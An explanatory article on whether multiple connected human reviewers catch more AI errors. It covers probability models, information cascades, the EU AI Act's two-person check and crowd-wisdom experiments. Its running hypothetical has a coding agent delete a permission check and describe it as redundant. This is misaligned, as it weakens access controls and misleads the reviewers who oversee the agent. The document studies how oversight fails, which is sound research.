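# Do closely connected human overseers catch more AI errors, or share the same blind spots?

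## Why several people check an AI's work, and what connects them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which "one or more people" monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Organisations often choose more than one person, expecting that one will notice what another misses. How well this works depends partly on what connects the people, which can range from a shared rulebook to, in a few laboratory trials, equipment that carries a signal from one brain to another.

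A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself once someone gives it a task. Suppose a developer asks one to speed up a slow page that a company's staff use to export customer records. The agent finds what looks like a duplicate check of the user's permissions, deletes it, and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main program. The page is now fast and the automated tests pass, but the deleted check was the only thing that kept staff in one country from exporting another country's records. Three reviewers look at the change: the developer who gave the agent the task, a database engineer and a security engineer. A reviewer, or overseer, is a person who checks an AI system's output or actions and can flag, correct or stop them. Are three reviewers much better than one here? Would they do better or worse if they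 saw one another's verdicts, or discussed the change first?

Many agent-written changes get less scrutiny than that. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public activity on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent; the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. That developer could be counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for people's depends on this choice.

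The number of names beside a code change is a poor guide to the number of separate judgments behind it. Among agent-written changes that drew any recorded review, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.63% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8.08% only by humans, though people may inspect code without leaving a comment. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands steering an agent, compared with 1.63% on human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise describes humans as often supervising the agent rather than independently reviewing what it submitted. At the startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), coding agents acted through employees' own accounts, so a name in the log was weaker evidence that a person had done anything.

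### What another reviewer can and cannot catch

A reviewer can miss a faulty item or raise a false alarm about a sound one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. For this to succeed, the cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An extra reviewer helps much more with some of these requirements than with others.

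Suppose the database engineer reads the change late in the day and overlooks the deleted line. This is a random slip, because she would have caught it on another day and her tiredness doesn't make the security engineer more likely to miss the same line. Adding reviewers can make up for slips like this. If two reviewers each independently miss one faulty change in five, only one in twenty-five will get past both of them.

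Now suppose the agent's summary describes the line as redundant, and the file that would show otherwise is in a part of the system that none of the three reviewers can open. Or suppose all three learned the same house rule, that one permission check per page is enough. Either situation produces systematic errors, which recur on every reading and which a fourth or tenth reviewer with the same access and training will repeat. In the extreme case, everyone misses the same changes, and one in five still gets through however many reviewers there are.

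Most human weaknesses in checking an AI's work are partly individual and partly shared. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on the UK AI Security Institute's site, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including limited attention, biased judgement and limited expertise. Lapses of attention are the most likely to differ from person to person. Biases and gaps in expertise will tend to recur across a team whose members share a background.

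An accident in one study gave direct evidence that some human errors cancel out when people vote. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception. Each committee's verdict was the most common answer among three people. On one set of factual questions, however, leftover data had given the people who worked without AI help about seven answers per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger panels looked better purely because more people were voting, and the difference was enough to reverse the apparent effect of the AI help, so the researchers removed the extra answers. Voting still left many errors. With the panels evened out, committees working without AI help got 62.5% of 3,957 items right, on material the researchers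 had chosen to leave room for mistakes.

Systematic errors matter most when there is no second chance to correct them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a case where AI systems do AI safety research and people must judge the results. An overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The paper also expresses doubt that existing protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong at once.

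### Independence, and two ways of losing it

Two reviewers are independent if, once you know whether an item is faulty, knowing one reviewer's verdict does not help you predict the other's. Two good reviewers will agree most of the time because both are responding to the same code, so agreement alone does not show that they influence each other. The test is whether, among the faulty changes, the security engineer is more likely to pass the ones that the database engineer passed. The same test applies to false alarms among the sound changes.

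Error correlation measures how far reviewers tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0, when their errors are independent, to 1, when they always err together. Shi and colleagues also use a simpler quantity, excess joint error, which is the share of items that both parties get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two reviewers each miss one faulty change in five. By chance, they would both miss 4% of the faulty changes. If they always miss the same ones, they both miss 20%, and the excess is 16 percentage points. The study compared people with AI models and found an error correlation of about 0.41 between a human committee and a model, and 0.60 between the two main models. So people who had no help from a model still shared many of its errors, presumably because some items are hard for everyone.

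Reviewers' errors can become correlated through coupling or a common cause. Coupling is any channel by which one reviewer's judgment affects another's. A common cause makes reviewers err together without any contact, as when they share the same training, evidence or AI assistant. In a study by Shi and colleagues, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time on questions that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got wrong. Committees whose members each saw a list of candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. A different form of help, from Google's Gemini, was associated with a similar drop. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so the comparison does not prove that the assistant caused the drop. It is still consistent with the concern that people whom the same assistant pulls towards the same wrong answers will probably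 make overlapping errors, even if they never meet.

The two problems need different remedies. Putting the three reviewers in separate rooms removes the coupling, but it doesn't correct the misleading summary that all three have read.

The harm from correlated errors also depends on how a team combines its reviewers' verdicts. Under a one-flag rule, a flag from any reviewer stops an item. Adding reviewers can only reduce misses, but it also produces more false alarms, so the rule suits work where a miss is far worse than a delay. A majority rule stops an item only if more than half the reviewers flag it. That protects the team from one overcautious reviewer, but it lets two mistaken reviewers overrule one who is right. Suppose only the security engineer objects to the deleted line, and her colleagues persuade her to drop the objection. This changes nothing under a majority rule, because they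 would have outvoted her anyway, but under a one-flag rule the team misses an error that her flag would have caught.

### From shared guidelines to a brain link

Couplings differ in how much of one reviewer's judgment reaches another, and how early. The table runs roughly from loose to tight.

| Form of coupling | What one reviewer gets from another | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared guidelines | Past rulings, written up as rules | The security engineer's ruling on an earlier change is on everyone's checklist |
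| Visible verdicts | An approval or a flag, often without reasons | The database engineer sees one approval before she opens the change |
| Review in sequence | A verdict, plus the effects of whatever the earlier reviewer fixed or filtered out | The security engineer gets only the changes that the database engineer has passed |
| Discussion to consensus | Reasons, doubts, confidence, and some pressure to agree | The three meet and give a single answer |
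| Brain link | A signal read from one person's brain and delivered to another's | One engineer's reaction reaches another before either has spoken |

Guidelines can be either coupling or a common cause. A checklist built from colleagues' rulings counts as coupling because it passes their judgment to the next reviewer, while a rulebook from outside the team is a common cause. Visible verdicts and review in sequence also overlap, because people rarely finish at the same moment and later reviewers can usually see earlier verdicts. But a sequence can also determine what the later reviewer sees.

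A reviewer can also affect how a colleague works without passing on any verdict. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. By writing down who did what, they found a risk that responsibility would be diluted between the two designated overseers, since each could assume the other was checking.

### Why teams want contact anyway

The best argument for coupling is that some faults are invisible to any one person. Suppose the database engineer knows that the export page can reach records from every country, but assumes another part of the program enforces the limits. The security engineer knows that no other part does, but believes the page reaches only local records. Working alone, each approves the change. Independent votes are good at cancelling random errors but bad at combining what different people know, so no voting rule can recover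 the fault from these two approvals. A two-minute conversation between the engineers might reveal it.

Contact between reviewers also saves time, because a later reviewer can build on an earlier one's notes. This helps when agents produce code faster than people can read it. Code review has long served purposes besides finding defects, and Agarwal and colleagues list knowledge transfer, onboarding new staff, team awareness and governance among them. Junior engineers, for example, learn from reading senior colleagues' comments. Reviewers who confer are also more likely to treat similar changes alike, which matters to the people whose work they judge, although consistent judgments can still be wrong.

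However, each of these channels may spread mistakes as readily as knowledge. The notes that save the security engineer an hour also direct her attention to some places and away from others. Three approvals after a discussion may reflect one person's opinion and two people's trust in it, though the log will still show three approvals. That may be fine if the other two trusted the right person.

### A law that asks for separate checks

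European lawmakers have required separate checks in one case, for remote biometric identification systems, under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act. The Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes these systems as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing data such as facial images with a reference database. An example would be a camera that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. Recital 54, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, excludes biometric verification, such as confirming that a traveller is the person named in her passport.

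According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, an organisation using such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. In effect this is a one-flag rule, since either person can block a match by declining to confirm it.

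The article does not define "separately". Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, automatic entries in the system's log could be a sufficient record of the separate checks. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not necessarily that the second did so without knowing the first one's answer. Both people also start from the same candidate match, a common cause that the rule does not remove.

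The requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a person can lose their liberty because of a false match.

The rule does not apply yet, either. A 2025 proposal to amend the Act, in a document from the Council of the EU, still said that most of the rules on high-risk systems would start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date for the group that includes remote biometric identification to 2 December 2027. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), called the postponement of the high-risk obligations the most consequential of them. Systems in use before 2 December 2027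 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. No one yet has experience of how the two-person check works as a legal duty.

### How close the evidence comes

Evidence about connected reviewers comes from several fields, and most of it was not gathered with AI in mind. Probability theory gives exact answers about misses and false alarms, but only for reviewers who behave as the model assumes. Laboratory experiments can compare groups with and without contact, but the participants are usually volunteers estimating quantities or answering quiz questions. Records from working review systems, such as those in medicine or software, cover trained people with something at stake, but managers seldom assign contact at random, and the true answer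 may never be known. Trials that link or pool brain signals test the tightest coupling, but on small groups and simple tasks. Experiments with people checking AI output use the relevant task, but mostly without contact between the reviewers. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, raters worked through the items individually and the researchers combined their votes afterwards. Few studies have asked several people in contact with one another to find known faults in an AI system's work.

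## What probability theory and models of influence predict

Until more such studies exist, the most precise predictions about connected reviewers come from mathematics. They rest on assumptions about how people err and influence one another, and modest changes to those assumptions can greatly change the predictions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of the confidence in panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about majority votes between two answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are independent in whether they are right, and that each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

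Suppose three reviewers are each independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, for a total of 78.4%. With five such reviewers the figure is 83.7%, and with 25 it is about 98%. But when reviewers are more often wrong than right, a majority is less accurate than a single reviewer. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

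When people check an AI system's work, each reviewer's chance of being right needs to exceed one half separately for faulty items and for sound ones. If faults are rare, a reviewer who approves almost everything will be right most of the time, yet she may catch only a third of them. A majority vote among such reviewers would catch fewer faults than any one of them alone.

The independence assumption fails whenever reviewers' errors have a common cause, even if the reviewers never meet. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a court where sunny weather makes every juror more lenient.

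One repair is to treat the common causes as known. Once you hold constant the weather, the evidence and everything else the reviewers share, their remaining errors are independent, provided they don't influence one another. But the theorem also assumes that each reviewer is right more often than wrong, and this may well be false for changes that come with a misleading summary. The repair therefore tends to violate the competence assumption on some items, which the encyclopedia's entry treats as a fundamental tension in the theorem.

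Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem that allows for problems most people get wrong. They call a problem easy if each person has some probability p above one half of getting it right, and hard if that probability is 1 − p. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose four faults in five are easy, and each reviewer catches five in six of the easy faults but only one in six of the hard ones. Each reviewer then catches 70% of faults overall. A majority of five catches 78%, compared with 83.7% for independent reviewers of the same individual accuracy, and no majority, however large, can catch more than 80%.

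Majority voting makes reviewers less likely to catch the hard faults. A single reviewer catches 16.7% of them, but a majority of five catches only 3.5%, because a reviewer who sees the problem is usually outvoted. Under a one-flag rule, where one reviewer's flag is enough, five reviewers would miss 8% of all faults and ten would miss about 3%. Extra reviewers keep helping under this rule as long as each has some chance of seeing what the others overlook.

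### How many independent reviewers a connected panel is worth

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem covers votes that are correlated through common causes, without contact between the voters. In 1992, Krishna Ladha proved a result that applies whatever the source of the correlation. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states that result as a lower bound on the probability that a majority is right, d²/(d² + σ²). Here d is the expected number of correct votes beyond half the panel, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which includes a covariance for every pair of voters. If people tend to be right and wrong together, σ² rises and the bound falls. The bound can still approach 1 in a large panel if the average correlation is low enough.

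Negative correlations improve the guarantee. In a review team, a negative correlation would mean that the security engineer is especially likely to catch what the database engineer misses. Such a pair is better than an independent one, which is a reason to choose reviewers with different training as well as to keep them from copying each other.

Ladha's result gives a lower bound on how often the majority is right, and real panels can do much better. For five reviewers with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.2, the bound is only 35%.

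A more popular summary is the effective number of reviewers. Suppose n reviewers each have accuracy p, and every pair has error correlation r. If they were independent, the variance of the share who are right would be p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the size of the independent panel whose share of correct votes would vary just as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

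Five reviewers with a correlation (r) of 0.2 are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent reviewers. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so a panel with this correlation can't match more than five independent reviewers. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula for groups of problem-solvers. In its example, the combined vote of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 is no more precise than that of about ten independent members.

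The formula gives a good reason to avoid adding people who think alike. It is less reliable for predicting how many faults a team will miss, because it matches the variability of the votes, not the chance of any particular pattern of errors. Its predictions are far off for a one-flag rule, which fails only if every reviewer misses the fault.

### Five reviewers under two rules

Suppose five reviewers each miss 30% of faults. With probability 0.2, all five share one judgment, perhaps because they deferred to whoever spoke first. Otherwise, they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then 0.2.

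Under the one-flag rule, five independent reviewers who each miss 30% of faults together miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A connected team whose members all reach the same verdict in 20% of cases, and judge independently in the rest, misses 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.24%, or 6.2%, which is about 25 times as many. Under the majority rule, the independent team misses 16.3% and the connected team misses 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 16.3%, or 19.0%.

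The rules respond so differently because they depend on independence to different degrees. A one-flag team gets nearly all its protection from independence, because five people would have to miss the same fault separately. When they share a judgment, the team is only as good as one person, and those occasions account for 97% of the faults it misses. A majority of five reviewers misses 16.3% of faults even when they judge independently. Sharing a judgment on a fifth of the changes raises the miss rate to 30% on those changes, which adds less than three percentage points overall.

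Contact may also make each reviewer more accurate, for example because the database engineer learns something from the security engineer. For the connected team to match the independent one under the majority rule, individual accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 72%, which a short conversation might achieve. Under the one-flag rule, it would have to rise to about 99%.

Shared judgment also affects false alarms. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly flags 10% of sound changes. Under the one-flag rule, five independent reviewers would stop 41.0% of all sound changes. Sharing a judgment reduces this to 34.8%, because more of the reviewers' mistakes fall on the same changes. Under the majority rule, it instead raises false alarms from 0.9% to 2.7%.

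A team with good reason to stop work on a single flag also has good reason to protect its reviewers' independence. In a thousand changes, of which 50 are faulty, sharing causes about three more missed faults and 59 fewer false alarms, so it helps a one-flag team only if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Between these two rules, however, independent reviewers should prefer the one-flag rule only if a miss is at least 47 times as bad. A one-flag team that would benefit from sharing has therefore probably chosen the wrong rule.

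All this assumes that reviewers share either everything or nothing. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter independently decides, with some probability, to copy an opinion leader. The leader doesn't vote but is as accurate as everyone else. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two voters is the square of the copying probability, so a correlation of 0.2 requires each reviewer to copy the leader about 45% of the time. The table compares this with the other cases.

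| How the five reviewers' errors are related | Missed faults, one-flag | False alarms, one-flag | Missed faults, majority | False alarms, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.24% | 41.0% | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| All share one judgment on a fifth of changes | 6.2% | 34.8% | 19.0% | 2.7% |
| Each copies the same leader 45% of the time | 2.6% | 32.0% | 23.6% | 5.2% |

Both connected teams have a correlation of 0.2, yet one misses more than twice as many faults as the other under the one-flag rule and fewer under the majority rule. The opinion leader seldom captures all five people at once, but often captures three. The accuracy needed to break even also changes, to about 92% under the one-flag rule and 77% under the majority rule, which narrows the gap between them.

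The models diverge further as the team grows. If everyone shares one judgment on a fifth of changes, a very large panel deciding by majority misses 6% of faults. With the opinion leader, majority rule works best with seven reviewers, who miss 23.3%. Adding more reviewers raises the miss rate towards 30%, the same as for one person, because they copy the leader too often. When the leader is wrong, a reviewer is right only if she ignores the leader and judges correctly by herself. If she copies more than two times in seven, she is right less than half the time in those cases, so the majority of a large panel repeats every one of the leader's mistakes. This threshold corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. Karge's general condition for the success of large panels gives the same threshold for these numbers.

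A manager who reads the log can't see these differences directly, only the votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies panels of AI models from this point of view and notes that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Suppose faulty and sound changes are equally common and each of five reviewers is 70% accurate on both. If the reviewers judge independently, a unanimous verdict is right 98.6% of the time. If they share one judgment on a fifth of changes and judge the rest independently, it is right 82% of the time. In the second case, a manager who assumed the reviewers were independent would expect about one in 70 unanimous approvals to be wrong, when the true figure is nearly one in five.

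Even a panel of independent reviewers can be a poor use of a fixed amount of time. Arrhenius and Markström compare one person who studies a question for the full time with three people who each get a third of it. In their simplest case, accuracy starts at 50% and rises in proportion to study time. If one reviewer would reach 70%, three reviewers with a third of the time would reach 57% each, and their majority would be right only 60% of the time. Each member of the larger group would have to learn more than twice as fast for the group to have any advantage. Contact between reviewers might help them learn that fast, so a rule against talking has a drawback that the earlier calculations leave out.

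### How a wrong verdict can spread down a line of reviewers

The calculations so far assume a rate at which people copy one another. Two models from 1992 instead derive the copying from sensible behaviour, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In both, people decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. The result can be an information cascade, a run of decisions in which people copy earlier choices, so their choices no longer reflect their own evidence.

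To illustrate the second model, suppose a change is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each reviewer reads it alone and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. She then records whichever verdict is more likely to be correct, given her impression and the verdicts already in the log. If both are equally likely, she tosses a coin. The first three reviewers are Ann, Bob and Carol, names used in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). The change they are reviewing is faulty.

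Ann has only her own impression to go on, so she correctly flags the change 70% of the time and passes it 30% of the time. Bob can work out Ann's impression from her verdict. If his own agrees with it, he records the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out exactly and he tosses a coin. This leaves three possibilities:

- Both flag the change, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 59.5%.
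- Both pass it, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 19.5%.
- They disagree, with probability 21%.

Suppose that both passed it, but Carol's impression is that it is faulty. Two passes are about three times as likely for a sound change as for a faulty one (59.5% against 19.5%), while her own impression is only 2.3 times as likely for a faulty change as for a sound one (70% against 30%). Together, these give a 57% probability that the change is sound, so she passes it. She would have passed it whatever she thought of the code, so the next reviewer learns nothing from her verdict. He has only the same two informative verdicts to go on, so he also passes the change whatever he thinks of it, as does every reviewer after him.

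If Ann and Bob disagreed, their verdicts cancel out and Carol is in Ann's original position. The process restarts with the same chances until both reviewers in a pair give the same verdict. The probability that the line settles on the wrong answer is therefore 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. After ten reviewers, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.04%, and reviewers who join later make no difference.

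An endless line of reviewers who can see one another's verdicts is thus wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single reviewer and 21.6% for three who vote without seeing one another's verdicts. The reviewers in the line weren't lazy or deferential. Each made the best use of the information available, but this kept her own evidence from the people after her.

Blocking a change after a single flag offers little protection when reviewers can see earlier verdicts. If everyone still records their best guess, a faulty change gets through whenever Ann and Bob both pass it, because everyone after them will pass it too. This lets through 19.5% of faulty changes, compared with 0.24% for five reviewers who cannot see earlier verdicts. But with reviewers this inaccurate, visible verdicts reduce false alarms from 83% to 40.5% of sound changes. These figures would change if reviewers treated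 a flag as a request for a second look and raised one whenever they had a doubt. The instructions reviewers receive may therefore matter as much as whether they can see the log.

The model also suggests remedies. If each torn reviewer recorded her own impression instead of tossing a coin, the line would settle on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time. The cascade would also do much less harm if people could see the evidence as well as the verdicts. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, later people almost surely reach the right answer when everyone can see all the earlier impressions, because the evidence keeps accumulating. When people see only actions, they get less than half of the possible improvement over judging alone. They get about 18% of it when each person's own impression is 70% accurate. By this reasoning, an approval with a note of what the reviewer checked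 is much better than a bare approval.

More detailed verdicts can help for the same reason. If each reviewer could report an exact probability that the change is faulty, her report would reflect even a small difference in her impression, and a cascade would normally not form. Banerjee's model is an exception because people choosing a point on a continuous line gain only if they hit exactly the right one, so copying someone's exact choice is better than landing nearby. Reviewers trying to identify the one faulty line in a program may be in a similar position. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that adding a few answer options doesn't always help.

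The order of reviewers matters too. If Ann is known to be slightly better than everyone else, say 71% accurate, Bob will follow her even when his impression disagrees, and so will everyone after him. The whole group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all the reviewers are equally good, so a small improvement in the first reviewer makes the group worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a traditional safeguard from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from most junior to most senior so that junior members gave their views before hearing those of their seniors.

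Cascades are also fragile. Carol was only 57% confident when she suppressed her doubt, and later reviewers have no more evidence than she did. One new piece of public evidence, as reliable as a single reviewer's impression, can be enough to make the next reviewer use her own judgment. A failing test that everyone can see might therefore overturn twenty approvals. In this respect, a cascade is easier to correct than errors from a shared rulebook, because people using the same rulebook would misread the new evidence in the same way.

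In review work, faulty and sound changes are rarely equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. If only 5% of changes are faulty, a reviewer with 70% accuracy who suspects a fault should still believe the change is probably sound. If she records whichever answer is more likely, she will approve everything, even if she reviews first and has no colleagues to copy. Organisations avoid this by asking reviewers to flag changes at a much lower level of suspicion, and the chance of a wrong cascade then depends on that level.

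### When reviewers keep averaging one another's opinions

In a discussion, unlike a queue, people can revise their opinions. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a standard model of this in 1974. Each person starts with a numerical opinion, such as the probability that a change is faulty. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own opinion and the others they can hear, using weights that stay fixed. *Networks* (2016) gives conditions under which the group reaches consensus, chiefly that each person's opinion can influence everyone else's, directly or through intermediaries. People in this model also count some opinions more than once, because they don't account for where a colleague's latest view came from.

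The final consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions, and each person's weight measures their influence on the group. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, assume that the initial opinions contain independent errors around the truth. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's weight shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the initial errors of overly influential people remain in the consensus.

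For example, a team might have a lead and four reviewers who talk only to the lead. Each reviewer gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to the lead's. The lead gives half to his own and divides the other half equally among the four. If the lead starts by thinking the change 20% likely to be faulty and the others each think it 80% likely, all five will think it 50% likely after one round. The plain average of their initial views was 68%.

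In this arrangement, the lead's opinion has half the weight in the final consensus, whether there are four reviewers, forty or four hundred. The consensus of the five people is as precise as the average of 3.2 independent opinions, and no team with this structure can exceed the equivalent of four. Correlated votes have a similar limit, but here everyone began with independent errors. If all the members had given one another equal weight, each additional person would have added the equivalent of one independent opinion.

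Golub and Jackson also find that how quickly people reach consensus is unrelated to whether they converge on the truth.

A person can be influential without being senior or well informed. If one reviewer never changes her mind and the others keep averaging their opinions with those of the people around them, the group will eventually adopt her opinion, even if it is wrong. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) addresses this kind of problem by looking for a simple variant of the averaging rule that still leads to the truth when some people don't follow it.

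Averaging works well for a question such as how long a repair will take, where errors in either direction can cancel out, but it works badly when a single flag is enough to stop a change. Suppose the security engineer thinks a change is 90% likely to be faulty and four colleagues think it is 10% likely. If each flags anything above 50%, her flag stops the change before they talk. After a discussion that weighs all five views equally, everyone holds the average view of 26% and nobody flags it. The team loses its only warning even though no one dominated the discussion and Golub and Jackson's condition poses no problem.

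Whether denser communication is harmful depends on how people use it. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) contrasts DeGroot's repeated averaging with a model in which people act once, in sequence, and assume each earlier action reflects only that person's own information. In large groups, density does not affect the accuracy of DeGroot averaging. In the sequential model, early actors have too much influence, and denser links make the group more likely to settle on a wrong answer. A reviewer who sees five approvals, four of which were responses to the first, will overestimate the evidence if she counts all five as independent. Reviewers who avoid this mistake can still go wrong, as the sequence with Bob and Carol did a quarter of the time.

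### Whether fewer links help a group find the truth

Reviewers may share not only verdicts but also results about which checking methods work. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations of scientists to study such sharing and found that, in some contexts, a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's experimental results.

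The simulations build on a problem that economists call a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), option A succeeds half the time and option B slightly more often. The agents know how good A is but are unsure about B. Each agent tries whichever option looks better to it, shares the results with its neighbours in the network, and updates its beliefs using its own results and theirs. Each agent hears from two others in a cycle and from all the others in a complete network. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a run ends when all the agents are almost certain that B is better, or when they all favour A and so nobody is testing B.

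In a complete network, an early run of bad luck with B reaches everyone at once. All the agents may then give up on B, leaving no new evidence about B to correct them. In a cycle, the bad results spread slowly, so some agents who haven't heard them keep testing B long enough to learn that it is better. This takes longer, and Zollman also found a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and how quickly it reaches the right conclusion.

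A review team might face a similar choice between reading agent-written code line by line and trying to break it with unusual inputs. If the second method works better but the team drops it after one fruitless week, the team will never learn that. A few reviewers who hadn't heard about that week might keep using the method and find out. This argument applies to choosing a method over many code changes, though, and gives no reason to keep reviewers from discussing a particular change.

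Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, reran the models with different settings and found that sparse communication helps only for a narrow range of hard problems. The problem has to be hard enough for early evidence to mislead the whole community. If B succeeds 55% of the time, it has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials, and so looking worse than A. If B succeeds 80% of the time, that chance is only 0.6%. Early evidence is then so rarely misleading that limiting communication only slows learning. The same is true if each agent runs many trials at once. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that decreasing connectivity is "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

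Their criticism is persuasive against limiting communication in general, but less so against keeping first verdicts private, which delays communication briefly and does not reduce what people eventually share. Zollman's agents also exchange new experimental results, and the cascade among Ann, Bob and Carol happened because they lacked that kind of evidence. Both lines of work are therefore compatible with team members recording their verdicts separately and then sharing everything they know.

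### What the models leave open

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* notes a common view among philosophers that network models of this kind show, at best, how something could happen. The jury theorem and its descendants are firmer, since their conclusions follow with certainty from their premises. But applying them to a real team requires measuring how accurate reviewers are on faulty items and on sound ones, and how both figures change once the reviewers are in contact.

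How reviewers behave is the least certain input. Carol ignored her own impression because she reasoned correctly about Bob's coin. A real reviewer may trust her own impression more than Carol did. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that some overconfidence can help people who decide later, because it reveals more private evidence. Or she may trust colleagues too much or dislike contradicting them, which would produce more copying than the model predicts. The experiments in the next section bear on which is more common.

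The voting calculations leave out what the database engineer and the security engineer could achieve by talking, when each had half of the knowledge needed to see the fault. A voting model can represent conversation only as higher individual accuracy, and the size of that gain has to be measured.

A single correlation is also not enough to describe how the errors overlap. An experimenter could distinguish the two connected teams in the table only by planting known faults and counting how often all the reviewers on a team miss the same fault.

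## Experiments in which people see one another's answers

In the previous section's models, the modeller chooses how readily people copy one another. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have measured this, usually by asking people factual questions, showing them how others answered, and letting them answer again. The participants can rarely talk, so they are much like reviewers who see one another's verdicts. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can also check whether seeing others' answers made anyone more accurate.

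### Five rounds of estimates

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). It tested whether the "wisdom of crowds" survives when people see one another's guesses. The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of the average of many guesses to be closer to the truth than most of the guesses are, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low.

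Their 144 participants were students at ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, who worked in twelve groups of twelve. Each sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders officials had registered in 2006. For each question a student gave five estimates in a row. What appeared on the screen between estimates depended on the condition:

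- With no information, students saw only their own last estimate.
- With averaged information, they also saw the mean of all twelve estimates from the round before.
- With full information, they saw a chart of everyone's estimates in every earlier round, and a list of the latest figures.

Each group answered two questions in each condition, which gave 24 sets of group answers per condition. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and an estimate more than 40% away earned nothing. Students earned nothing for agreeing with others, so their only financial reason to copy was to get closer to the truth.

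A few students guessed far too high, which raised the ordinary mean of the first estimates for murders to 838, when the true number was 198. The team therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses to reduce the effect of very large ones, and got 174. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77.1% of cases, while the ordinary mean was closer in only 21.3%.

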